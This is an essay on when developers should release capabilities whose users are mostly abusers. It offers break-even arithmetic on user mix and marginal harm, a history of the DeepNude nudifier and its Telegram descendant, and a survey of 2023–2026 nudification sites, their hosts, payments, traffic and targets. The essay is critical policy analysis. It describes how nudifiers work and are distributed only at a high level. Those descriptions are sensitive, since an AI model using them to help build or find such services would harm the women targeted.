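# Release decisions for capabilities with few benign users and many abusers

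## What the user mix is and why it matters for release

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use new software, in what form and on what terms. Most of these choices are commercial, but they become a matter of safety when the capability works and many of the people most likely to want it intend to use it against someone else. The clearest case is the nudifier, a program that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Stalkerware, which secretly reports the contents or location of another person's phone, is nearly as clear. Voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's speech from a recording, is harder to judge because both audiobook producers and fraudsters want it. In each case, the developer must decide who, if anyone, should get the tool when abusers may outnumber the people who benefit.

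Much depends on who turns up. The *user mix* is the share of a tool's users who are benign and the share who are abusive. The *use mix* is the same split for a tool's outputs or sessions. The two can lie far apart, since some people use a tool a hundred times more than others, and neither gives the amount of damage. For that one needs a *harm-weighted mix*, in which each output counts for as much good or harm as it does. Some invented figures for an image editor's first month show the difference:

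| Group | People | Images each | Images in all | Value of each image | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign users | 950 | 4 | 3,800 | +1 | +3,800 |
| Occasional abusers | 40 | 10 | 400 | −200 | −80,000 |
| Heavy abusers | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | −5 | −50,000 |

Ninety-five percent of the tool's users are benign, but 73 percent of the images are abusive, and ten people made 70 percent of all the images. Weighing harm against benefit makes the tool look worse still, with about 34 units of harm for each unit of benefit. The ten heavy users are not the main source of that harm if they make near-identical pictures of actresses and keep most of them private, while occasional abusers make a few pictures of a classmate and send them round the school. In that case, a cap of ten images per person would remove 70 percent of the images but only 38 percent of the harm.

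Heavy users matter in real data too, though less than in the example. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 paid requests from the first 14 months of a commissioning feature on Civitai, a website where people share image models. They found 323 requests for depictions of real people, and the most active fifth of requesters had posted about 56 percent of them. The figure was 49 percent for sexually explicit requests of all kinds. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, so the 56 percent figure reflects demand for likenesses more than demand for abuse. It may also understate how uneven the eventual output was, because most requests on the site were for a small add-on file that teaches a model new content, and one such file can be used to make any number of pictures.

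### Which releases a developer can undo

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale. The important difference between levels is what the developer can still do after launch. That depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run.

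| Option | Who gets what | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Nobody outside the company uses the model | Release it later |
| Staged access | A small group first, more people only after review | Stop at any stage, if nobody outside holds the weights |
| Gated access | Only people who pass a condition, such as payment, an identity check, vetting or proof of consent | Close accounts or tighten the condition |
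| Public hosted access | Anyone, through an app or website | Filter, monitor, ban users, switch the service off |
| Public API access | Anyone, through code that other software can call | The same, though abuse may arrive through another firm's product |
| Open weights | Anyone can download, run and alter the model | Ask hosting sites to remove it; existing copies remain |
| Fully open release | Anyone gets the weights, the training data and the code | The same, and others can rebuild the model |

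Developers combine staged and gated release. Anthropic did so with Project Glasswing, which it announced on April 7, 2026. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the company chose which organisations got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws, while outside researchers had to use public models.

The main distinction is between hosting a model and letting people download it. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer of a hosted model can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. The developer has none of these controls over downloaded copies. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual abusers, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on. Mistral AI, a French company, even published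 one model through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in a 2024 report on open weights.

Gated downloads prove irreversible more often than their developers intend. Stability AI at first offered its image model Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta gave its language model Llama to researchers on request, and it was online within a week, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloadable systems but still a useful barrier. A cautious developer would plan as if the weights of a gated download will eventually become public. Even a hosted service is only partly reversible, because the images people have already made still exist after the company closes their accounts.

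Staging can also give one side a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model of a laboratory deciding when to give attackers and defenders of computer systems the same new AI model. Attackers need only one working exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. Giving both sides the model at once can leave defenders no better off, while giving it to defenders first puts them ahead. This result depends on defenders being able to use the same capability to protect themselves. A woman targeted with fake nudes can't use a nudifier that way. For a tool like that, staging does little more than give the developer time to see who uses it.

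A capability's user mix also depends on how it is released. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a system available from making it accessible, which also depends on the resources needed to run it, how easy it is to use and how useful it is. A model that must be run from a command line on a graphics card attracts different users from the same model in a phone app.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

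Nearly every measure that stops abuse also stops some honest use. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, named this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and proposed a way to weigh it. They start with the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires the capability to do harm, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. For a fake nude, a developer can act at the first stage by removing sexual images from the training data or turning away suspicious users, a social network can act at the second by detecting and deleting the picture, and a court can act at the third by punishing the maker.

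Bernardi and colleagues, with Anderljung as senior author, later divided the chain into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. The finer division suits images because making a fake nude and sharing it are separate acts, and someone may be able to step in between them.

Measures late in the misuse chain tend to target the right people, because by then one can see what a person made and what they did with it, whereas a developer often sees only a request. When Anderljung and Hazell were writing, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, and they worried that a filter for sexual content would block the words "breast stroke". They therefore think the case for restricting a capability itself is strongest when later measures fail, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects honest users.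 They give the nudifier DeepNude as an example of capabilities "that we simply should prefer not to exist".

Two ratios put this into numbers. The Value Ratio is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses. The Targetedness Ratio measures how well a particular measure separates the two:

Targetedness = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on legitimate uses)

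(Their prose defines this ratio upside down, but only their formula fits their advice that a high ratio counts in a measure's favour.) The product of the two ratios is the harm a measure prevents per unit of legitimate value it destroys. Ignoring running costs, the measure is worth having when the product is above 1.

If a tool's misuses do a fifth as much harm as its legitimate uses do good, its Value Ratio is 0.2. A filter that stops 80 percent of abusive requests and 4 percent of legitimate ones has a targetedness of 20. The product of the two numbers is 4, which means the filter prevents four units of harm for every unit of value it destroys. If half of the abusers it blocks succeed on a second try, the product falls to 2, and the filter still prevents more harm than the value it destroys. Withholding the tool affects all users equally, so its targetedness is 1 and the product is 0.2.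 The developer would destroy five units of value for every unit of harm prevented. If the Value Ratio were 5, as might be true of a nudifier, withholding the tool would prevent five units of harm for every unit of value destroyed.

Good targeting is hard, however. Anderljung and Hazell cite a classifier that OpenAI built to spot machine-written text, which caught 26 percent of it and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. The classifier was just under three times as likely to flag machine-written text as human writing, and they doubted that this was enough.

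### The break-even rule

Abusers often have other tools, so stopping them from using one may not stop the abuse, as the reasoning so far has assumed it would. *Marginal harm* is the harm a release causes beyond what would have happened with the tools already available. *Displacement* occurs when abusers who lose access to one tool move to another. The more displacement there is, the less harm a developer prevents by withholding a release.

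Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in physical places. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. It found displacement in 26 percent of 574 observations and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the project's target, in 27 percent. The 26 percent figure measures how often some crime moved, not how much, and changing websites takes less effort than changing neighbourhoods. Still, the review is a good reason not to assume that everybody a developer turns away will go elsewhere.

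In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) centred their method for judging open models on marginal risk. They judged this risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for digitally altered intimate images. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an image model adapted to depict a particular person lets someone with no skill make them. They also said that their method cannot settle a release decision, because it cannot weigh the benefits against the risk.

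A simple break-even rule can do that trading. Let *p* be the share of users who are benign, *b* the benefit to each benign user, *h* the harm done by each abuser, and *m* the fraction of that harm that is marginal. Release pays only if

p·b > (1 − p)·h·m

which rearranges to

p > h·m ÷ (b + h·m).

Suppose that each abuser does 50 times as much harm as a benign user gets benefit, and that half of the harm would have happened anyway. Then *b* is 1, *h* is 50, *m* is 0.5, and *p* must exceed 25/26, or about 96 percent. The developer needs more than 25 benign users for each abuser. Other values of *h* and *m*, with *b* still at 1, give these break-even shares:

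| Harm per abuser (*h*) | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 71% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 96% | 98% |
| 500 | 98% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

This applies Anderljung and Hazell's arithmetic to withholding. Withholding affects every user but prevents only the fraction *m* of the abusers' harm, so its targetedness is *m*, and the product in their calculation is (1 − p)·h·m ÷ (p·b).

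A release can do more harm than good even when abusers are a small minority of users. In the worked example, one in twenty is enough. A tool with mostly abusive users can still pass if the harm is slight or nearly all of it would have happened anyway. A developer who says that abusers would "just use something else" is claiming that *m* is close to zero. With *h* at 50 and half of the users abusive, *m* would have to be below 0.02, which is a strong claim to make without evidence.

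The fraction also differs between abusers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats marginal risk as a delay, measured separately for each actor, and that approach works well here. When a nudifier closes, someone who is good with Photoshop is delayed by an afternoon, while a fourteen-year-old may lose the ability to make such images altogether. Honest users have substitutes too, so *b* should include only the benefit they could not get elsewhere. Otherwise the rule will be biased towards release.

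*h·m* also varies with the form of release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm of each success, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and scales the result by how exposed the model is. Public API access counts as 1, gated access counts as less, and open weights can count as more because people can copy them and remove the safeguards. A developer should therefore work out the break-even share for each form of release, using the user mix it would attract. For example, a tool that fails as a free app may pass if it is offered only to 200 vetted film studios.

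### What the rule leaves out

The tool benefits people who chose to use it and harms people who did not. With synthetic NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery of a real person, made or altered with software), the people harmed are mostly women. Of the 323 Civitai requests for real people that Ghosh and colleagues found, 289 were for women. A total of everyone's benefits and harms doesn't show this, because it would be the same if the harm fell evenly on the users themselves.

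Many people would also refuse to weigh benefits against harms in this way. They think a person has a right not to appear in a fake nude, and that no number of satisfied users makes up for violating it. The rule can't account for such a right, because a high enough *b* or *p* would justify releasing anything. One can set *h* very high to get the answer one wants, but then the answer comes from the conviction and the formula adds nothing. It is more honest to decide first whether a tool's main use violates someone's rights, and to use the rule only for tools like voice cloning, where the main use may be harmless and the dispute is over the other uses.

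Before launch, nobody knows *p*, and *h* is a guess about misuses that may include some nobody has thought of. This uncertainty matters most for releases that cannot be undone. In the worked example, suppose the benign share is equally likely to be 94 or 100 percent. The release loses 0.56 units per user at 94 percent and gains 1 at 100 percent, so a developer who publishes the weights can expect an average gain of 0.22. A developer who hosts the model can close the service if the share turns out to be 94 percent, which raises the expected gain to nearly 0.5, less whatever harm people do before the shutdown. A developer can also stage the release, hoping to learn the share while less is at stake, either by starting with a small group of users or by releasing smaller versions of the model first, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

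The rule also applies to only one release at a time. Each developer in a series can argue that its own model adds little to what is already available, and each may be right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such small increases can add up to a substantial rise in total risk. The baseline for *m* shifts with every release, so a tool that would have been indefensible as the first of its kind can look harmless once similar tools are available.

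## DeepNude: a nudification program withdrawn days after launch

DeepNude was a nudification program for desktop computers. An anonymous programmer put it on sale on June 23, 2019 and withdrew it four days later, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. Others kept copying it, and two weeks after the withdrawal someone launched a free bot that did the same thing on a phone.

### Launch and withdrawal

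The programmer, who called himself Alberto, described his method in Motherboard's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, the June 26 article that exposed the program. He started from pix2pix, an open-source method for turning one kind of picture into another, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published in 2017. He trained it on more than 10,000 nude photos of women. The software found the clothing in a picture, estimated where the parts of the body would be and painted them in, so the result showed a real face on an invented body. This took about 30 seconds, and installing the program required no technical skill.

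DeepNude worked only on women. When Motherboard's journalists gave it a picture of a man, it replaced his trousers with a vulva. Alberto said this was because nude pictures of women are easier to find online, and that he hoped to add a male version. The results were passable for sharp, well-lit photos of women in bikinis and often poor for other photos.

The free version covered part of each image with a large watermark. The $50 version replaced it with a small "FAKE" stamp in a corner, where anyone could crop it out. Alberto later called the watermarks a safety measure, but he was charging people to remove most of that protection. Charging for access can keep out casual abusers, but here it gave the more usable fakes to anyone willing to pay.

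Within hours of the article, the program's server was down. Its Twitter account at first promised to be back "in a few days", according to CNN's *A terrifying app for making any woman appear naked was killed off* (2019), but on the afternoon of June 27 it announced that the program was being withdrawn. In the statement, quoted in Cole's *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* (2019), Alberto wrote that he had expected to sell a few copies a month, and that if 500,000 people used the program, "the probability that people misuse it is too high". He promised refunds and asked people who had a copy not to share it. Those copies still worked, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*.

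Deeptrace, a company that monitored fake video and images, collected the site's own traffic figures. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) report 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for June, and think most of them came in the day after the exposé. The article that ended the program had also publicized it. Motherboard had illustrated the story with censored fakes of five celebrities, which it took down the next day with an apology.

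Alberto had been comfortable with a few buyers a month but stopped when he pictured half a million users, a number he may have taken from the site's visits. But the break-even rule in the previous section doesn't depend on the number of users. If one buyer in five is an abuser, the balance of harm and benefit per buyer is the same for 50 buyers as for 500,000. A small release does less damage in total, but he could have asked who his buyers would be before he set a price.

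Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against non-consensual pornography, welcomed the shutdown but rejected the reasoning behind it. She objects in AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) that the program's intended use was already predatory. If so, "misuse" is the wrong word, because it implies that the program had a proper use.

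### The benign uses, and what the maker could have known

Alberto claimed that the program had a legitimate use, entertainment. He told Motherboard that as a child he had been fascinated by advertisements for X-ray glasses in old magazines, that he was a technology enthusiast and not a voyeur, and that he needed money after some failed start-ups. This explains why he wrote the program, and perhaps why someone might enjoy it, but the entertainment consisted of seeing a particular woman naked without asking her. The software did not check whether she had agreed, and it processed pictures from *Sports Illustrated*'s swimsuit issues when Motherboard's journalists tested it.

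The program had possible harmless uses that he didn't mention. A woman could alter a photo of herself, or a couple could agree to alter photos of each other, but they could also just take nude photos. An artist might want to undress a fictional character, but when Motherboard tried the program on the cartoon character Jessica Rabbit, it wrecked the image. Journalists and researchers had good reason to test the software, but only because it was dangerous. Benign users must have been a small share of the total, and each must have benefited little.

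The demand from abusers was easy to see before June 2019. People had been making fake nudes of women since before Photoshop, and The Verge noted in 2020 that many forums existed where users shared fakes of celebrities and people they knew. In late 2017 a Reddit user started a forum for deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body, and filled it with pornography using actresses' faces. Reddit closed it in February 2018, and around the same time the image host Gfycat confirmed to Gizmodo that it was purging such clips. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in January 2019, five months before DeepNude went on sale, that fake videos of women were mostly pornographic. It gave the example of the media critic Anita Sarkeesian. Anonymous posters on deepfake forums had shared her contact details and looked forward to confronting her with a fake video of herself.

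Alberto told Motherboard, unprompted, that he had always asked himself whether the program could hurt someone. He answered that anyone could do the same in Photoshop "after a few hours of tutorial", and said, "If I don't do it, someone else will do it in a year."

Both are claims about marginal harm, and neither shows that it was close to zero. Motherboard estimated that even a skilled editor needed several minutes for each picture, and Alberto himself said a beginner would need a few hours to learn. DeepNude took 30 seconds and required no learning. If Photoshop had been an equal substitute, few people would have had a reason to pay $50. In his second answer, Alberto concedes a year's delay, which would have spared many women for that year. Even if nine-tenths of the harm would have happened anyway, justifying release at the earlier example's ratio of harm to benefit would still require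 more than five in six users to be benign.

### The copies

DeepNude ran on the buyer's own computer, so Alberto could not switch it off. He controlled only the rented server from which the program downloaded its trained model, three files totaling 2.1 gigabytes, after installation. He closed the server, but people had already saved the files. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019), published on July 2, describes hundreds of users trading cracked copies of the paid version with the model included. Some copies carried malware. Programmers had fixed the crashes and removed the automatic watermarks, so the pirated program worked better than the original but lacked its only safeguard. One Discord chat server where people offered the software had more than 20,000 members.

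A couple of days after withdrawing DeepNude, Alberto published its code on GitHub, as Clark (2019) recounts in *Import AI 154*. He argued that others had already replicated the program, so keeping the original private served no purpose. On July 19, three weeks after writing "We don't want to make money this way", he put the program up for sale on a business marketplace, and an anonymous buyer paid $30,000, according to Ajder and colleagues.

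GitHub disabled several copies in July after receiving abuse reports, citing its ban on sexually obscene material. Motherboard found that the programmers of one copy had rebuilt the program by reverse-engineering the original. GitHub said it did not proactively look for such projects, and by mid-July open-source copies had reappeared there, as Alptraum (2019) reported in *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn't the Software*. Two new websites offered what they called an improved DeepNude, which customers could use without a powerful computer or a pirated download. Prices ranged from $1 a photo to $20 for a month of unlimited use.

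This kind of harm had already happened by then. Poynter (2019) retold the story of Rose, a 27-year-old in Singapore who found a photo of herself on a sex forum. She was clothed when she took it months earlier, but the posted version showed her naked. Poynter linked the fake to clothes-removing software similar to DeepNude.

Most of the copies in these weeks were Alberto's own program, cracked, decompiled or rebuilt by people who had studied it. They show how fast a nudifier spreads once somebody has released one. The ingredients were public, but the copies are only weak evidence for Alberto's claim that someone else would soon have built the same thing.

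### The Telegram bot

The best-documented descendant, a bot (automated account) on the messaging service Telegram, appeared on July 11, 2019. A user sent it a photo of a woman and received a fake nude. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) studied it in *Automating Image Abuse* for the same company, by then renamed Sensity, and judged that it probably ran an open-source version of DeepNude. The bot ran on its operator's servers, so it worked on any smartphone. It was free, but for 100 roubles (about $1.50) users could buy 12 "premium coins" to remove the watermark and skip the queue.

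The researchers followed the bot and seven linked Telegram channels until the end of July 2020, counting members and images and examining who appeared in the pictures. They also read polls that users had answered in the main channel and searched the Russian social network VK for advertising. The seven channels had a little over 100,000 members in total, including 45,615 in the main channel, though many people probably belonged to more than one.

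Ajder and colleagues' best-known finding is that the bot's users had targeted about 104,852 women. That figure is a count of altered photos posted in the two busiest channels, so it includes a woman more than once if she appeared in several photos, and it leaves out images that users kept or sent privately. They thought the true number was likely much higher. They also reported that shared images grew by 198 percent over three months, but in the only channel for which they give monthly totals, the total rose by 62 percent between April and July 2020, from 14,942 images to 24,168. A limited number of the images appeared to show minors.

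The poll on targets is a rare case of a nudifier's users stating their purpose. Asked whom they wanted to undress, 70 percent chose private individuals and 16 percent chose celebrities. The 70 percent figure seems to combine more than one answer, since the Miami Herald gives 63 percent for women whom users knew in real life. Sensity's researchers found the poll still open in the main channel, where somebody had posted it on July 23, 2019, twelve days after the bot's launch.

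Only volunteers answered the poll, and nobody verified what they said. It asked whom they wanted to see but not whether the woman had agreed or what they would do with the picture, so some respondents may have meant a willing partner. But Ajder and colleagues found that most of the original images seemed to come from social media pages or private messages, and that the women probably did not know their pictures were being used. It is less clear what happened to the pictures outside Telegram. The study describes how someone could use them for extortion or public shaming, but the researchers could not tell how often anyone had.

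The poll of the bot's users would have surprised a developer who had looked only at deepfake videos. The State of Deepfakes, a 2019 report by Ajder and colleagues, found that 99 percent of the people shown on the five leading deepfake pornography sites worked in entertainment. Part of the difference arises because the report examined public websites, while the poll asked users what they wanted. Much of the rest is probably technical. One face-swapping service in 2019 asked for 250 photos of the target, which exist for an actress but seldom for a neighbour, whereas the bot needed one. A developer could have predicted from the bot's specification that this would change who could become a victim.

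The Telegram bot's users probably overlapped only in part with DeepNude's original visitors. In a poll that more than 7,200 of the bot's users answered, 70 percent placed themselves in Russia or other countries of the former Soviet Union, and many had arrived through VK or advertisements in other Telegram channels. DeepNude's rush of visitors had followed coverage in the English-language press. Alberto's withdrawal may well have stopped many of the people who came to his site in June, since they now had to find a cracked copy and risk malware, or wait for a paid site, but nobody counted how many gave up. The withdrawal did not stop others from bringing his software to new users, who found it cheaper and easier to use than the first buyers had.

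The bot's operator could have shut down the service for everyone at once, which Alberto could no longer do after the first download of DeepNude. The BBC's *Fake naked photos of thousands of women shared online* reports that the operator, known only as "P", called the bot "entertainment" and said its pictures were too unrealistic for blackmail. When the BBC tested the bot on photos of people who had agreed to it, the fakes were indeed poor, and one showed a woman with a navel on her diaphragm. P also said that his team blocked users when it saw pictures of minors, and that he would soon remove all the images.

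Telegram could have closed the channels too. Sensity's researchers reported their findings to Telegram, VK and the police, but neither company had replied when they published in October 2020. VK told the BBC that it blocks communities that distribute such links, although the researchers had found more than 380 pages there devoted to explicit deepfake images. Italy's data protection authority then opened an investigation into Telegram, according to Sensity.

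## Nudification services from 2023 to 2026

Alberto had to train DeepNude's model himself. By 2023 people who wanted to sell fake nudes could skip that work, because developers had released general image models such as Stable Diffusion with open weights. An operator could adapt one, put a web page in front of it and charge by the picture. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in late 2025 that girls in Australia, Brazil, South Korea, the United States and several other countries found out in 2023 that boys in their classes had turned photos of them into nudes. The new models probably changed supply more than they changed what users could do, because opening a nudification service had become about as easy as opening a web shop. Indicator's explanation is that the models let anyone target any woman with one photo and no skill, but the Telegram bot had offered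 that since 2019.

### How a nudifier is put together

Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudification websites for Indicator in 2025, partly by reading the sites' source code. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 in March 2026. Its analysts searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", followed links from the results and from social media posts, and checked each site by hand. They then looked up who hosted each site and who had registered its address.

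| Part of the service | What the surveys found | Who could refuse to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | Typically an adapted open model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux | The model's developer, but only before release |
| Hosting and delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare on 62 of 85 sites; Cloudflare on 104 of 181 and Vercel on 28 | Hosting and delivery companies |
| Web address | Namecheap on 65 of 181 | Domain registrars |
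| Sign-in | Google accounts on 53 of 85 | Google |
| Payment | Square's name on 39 of 181, Stripe's on 25, PayPal's on 20 | Payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Customers | Search results, links, advertisements, videos, app stores | Search engines, social networks, Apple and Google |

The payment figures are the least reliable because the institute's analysts counted names and logos on the pages without verifying that the accounts worked. When they examined 28 of the busier sites, they found card buttons that led to cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to notice what its customer is buying. Some sites also accept Stars, a currency that Telegram users buy through Apple's and Google's app stores, so the two companies handle some of the money even though they forbid nudification apps. The analysts found no evidence that the mainstream payment and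 hosting firms knew what they were supporting.

Prices have fallen far below DeepNude's $50. Most sites give away one to five pictures, then charge 10 to 50 cents each or $10 to $20 a month. A 2025 audit of 20 paid sites by Gibson and colleagues found prices as low as six cents, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026). These prices keep almost nobody out. Some operators also pay commissions to people who bring in customers. One claims to have paid out $2.6 million at rates of up to 40 percent. If that is true, the referred customers spent at least $6.5 million on a single site.

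The market has fewer businesses than websites. Among the 28 sites they studied closely, the institute's analysts found at least 12 groups of web addresses that each shared an operator. They identified these groups mainly by identical site icons. Running several addresses lets an operator cater to different tastes and stay in business if one is lost.

Suppliers are also concentrated, which affects marginal harm. Someone who opens the 182nd nudifier can say with some justification that *m* is close to zero, since customers already have 181 others. Cloudflare cannot say that about the 104 sites it serves, taken together. If it dropped them all, many would reappear with another company, because operators use standard software that they can set up again quickly. The institute therefore thinks that suppliers would have to act together and keep refusing service. Still, a joint refusal would interrupt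 more than half of the known market, whereas closing one site interrupts almost nothing.

### Search engines, advertising and app stores

The ten busiest of the 181 sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. About half were direct, meaning that people typed the address, used a bookmark or opened a link whose source was not recorded. Another 25 percent came from search engines, 16 percent from other websites, 3.6 percent from social networks and 2.7 percent from display advertisements.

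Campaigners have put most of their pressure on social networks and advertising, but search engines sent nudification services seven times as many visitors as all the social networks combined. Searches for nudification terms produced links to the tools on the first page of Google, Bing and Yahoo. When analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six chatbots for a list of such apps, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Copilot and DeepSeek all refused. Search companies would find refusing such requests harder because they index pages that others wrote, but Google and Microsoft already refuse the same request in their chatbots.

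Advertising matters more than its 2.7 percent share suggests, because some of the people who now arrive directly must have first heard of the site somewhere. In June 2025, Meta publicly committed to acting against ads for nudifiers. Indicator still found at least 9,156 such ads, for 11 tools, on Facebook and Instagram between September 10 and its article that autumn, and more than 25,000 in the year as a whole. The institute reports that the network-analysis firm Graphika found about 45,000 probably automated accounts on X that had promoted one nudifier since April 2025. YouTube, which bans links to sexually explicit sites, sent the ten busiest nudifier sites more visitors than any other social network did.

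App stores have acted more decisively. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women. Together the apps had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. According to the institute, both stores deleted most of them after the report. Its analysts, using common search terms, still found numerous nudifiers in March but none in June. The stores had removed apps advertised as nudifiers, but face-swapping and photo-editing apps with harmless descriptions can serve the same purpose.

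The 705 million figure needs care for the same reason. It counts downloads of apps capable of digitally undressing someone, and the average app earned 17 cents per download. Many people may have installed them for other purposes, such as previewing a haircut.

### Why traffic is not a count of abusers

Published estimates of the market differ widely. Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in one month of 2023, according to the institute. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports more than 38 million visits to ten sites in October 2026. All the website figures from 2025 onwards come from Similarweb or resemble its estimates. Similarweb models traffic from a sample of internet users because it can't see most sites' own logs.

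| Source | Period | Sites | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | One month in 2023 | 34 | 24 million unique visitors |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | More than 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | 54 million visits a month |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |
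| Mantzarlis | October 2026 | 10 | More than 38 million visits |

The apparent explosive growth and later slump in the table may reflect the choice of sites more than any real change. The figures for two lists of ten leading nudifiers, only two months apart, differ fivefold. The institute's list includes face-swappers, clothes-changers and general image and video editors that lacked safeguards against sexual images, and some of these have many ordinary users. Growth is plausible, but these numbers cannot measure it. Indicator's comparison of its own ten sites over time is sounder, and found a 4 percent rise in six months.

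Even a perfect count of visitors would differ from the number of abusers. Someone who tries four sites probably appears four times in the institute's total, which also includes journalists, police officers, victims, people who leave after ten seconds and people who upload their own picture. The total omits Telegram bots (the institute found at least 36), phone apps, 21 sites for which Similarweb had no data, and everyone who runs an open model at home.

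If each person visits two sites a month, 40 million monthly visitors, counted site by site, would be 20 million people. That would include 2 million abusers if one person in ten uploads a photo of someone who has not consented, or 200,000 if one in a hundred does. Either figure would be alarming, but traffic data cannot show which is closer to the truth, and neither figure measures the number of victims or images.

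### Who the users are and whom they target

No operator has published a breakdown of its customers, so the evidence about them comes from public requests for fake nudes, what the sites sell, and victims.

Cui and colleagues collected the largest set of requests. For 41 days from January 27, 2026, they copied the posts on a section of 4chan, an anonymous message board, where people upload a photo and ask others to make it sexual. They used a language model to pick out 16,876 requests, about 75 percent of which were for people who were not celebrities. An image classifier labeled 56 percent of the 24,105 resulting fake sexual images and videos as showing people who were not celebrities.

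Cui and colleagues contrast this with an earlier figure of 4.7 percent and conclude that nudification has shifted from celebrities to people in the users' own circles. It is doubtful that nudification used to focus on celebrities. The earlier studies looked at marketplaces and model-sharing sites, where producers publish whatever will attract a large audience. In the 2019 poll on the Telegram bot, 70 percent of users already said they wanted to undress private individuals. Customers seem to have given researchers much the same answer in both years. Cui and colleagues partly accept this, since they list reasons why researchers had overlooked private victims.

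The count also doesn't fully support the phrase "their own circles." The classifier treated anyone without wide public visibility as a non-celebrity, with a threshold of 10,000 followers for influencers, so it put a stranger whose photos the requester found on Instagram in the same category as his sister. The classifier was right on 88 of 100 test images. Some of the most active producers accepted only requests for people who were not famous, which may have pushed the share up. But several asked requesters for the woman's name and how they knew her, so many of the targets clearly were acquaintances.

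On 4chan, a shortage of skilled producers still limits abuse a little. Cui and colleagues could match only 23 percent of the requests to a result, although their face-matching software will have missed some matches. They identified 61 named producers who made a fifth of all the material, including one who made 780 items. Commercial nudifiers don't have this limit because they process every picture users upload. Cui and colleagues could not observe those sites, whose customers may differ from people willing to post a photo of a colleague on 4chan.

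Motives are harder to count. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's analysts gathered 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms between December 2025 and early March 2026 and read a selection closely. The motives they found included sexual gratification and the desire to control, punish or humiliate someone. One user asked for photos of a teacher to endanger her job. Another wanted to slip a fake nude into a woman's group chat while she was mentally fragile. Others named sisters and cousins, and 45 posts mentioned "my girlfriend" and 30 mentioned "my ex".

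These examples show that such motives exist, but not how common they are. The sample leans towards the worst cases, because people who want to humiliate somebody have a reason to post in public, while a user who makes pictures of a neighbour and keeps them to himself leaves nothing for researchers to read.

In a Save the Children survey in Spain, one in five young respondents reported that somebody had made a deepfake nude of them while they were minors, according to Lakatos and Mantzarlis, who write that British and American statistics show a similar reach. Respondents can report only the fakes they know of, and some may suspect a fake that does not exist. The share of abusers can also be smaller than the share of victims, since one boy who makes pictures of five classmates in a class of 25 would produce the same rate.

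The sites do little to keep children out. Of the 163 that the institute could open from the United Kingdom, two verified that visitors were adults, 61 asked them to click "yes", and 100 had no age check. British law has required effective age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025.

### The claimed consensual uses

The defence of nudifiers is that they can be used with consent. For example, an adult performer might want cheap images of herself to sell. Articles that list the best tools for undressing women often tell readers to use only photos of themselves or of people who have agreed, and some Telegram bots have a similar rule.

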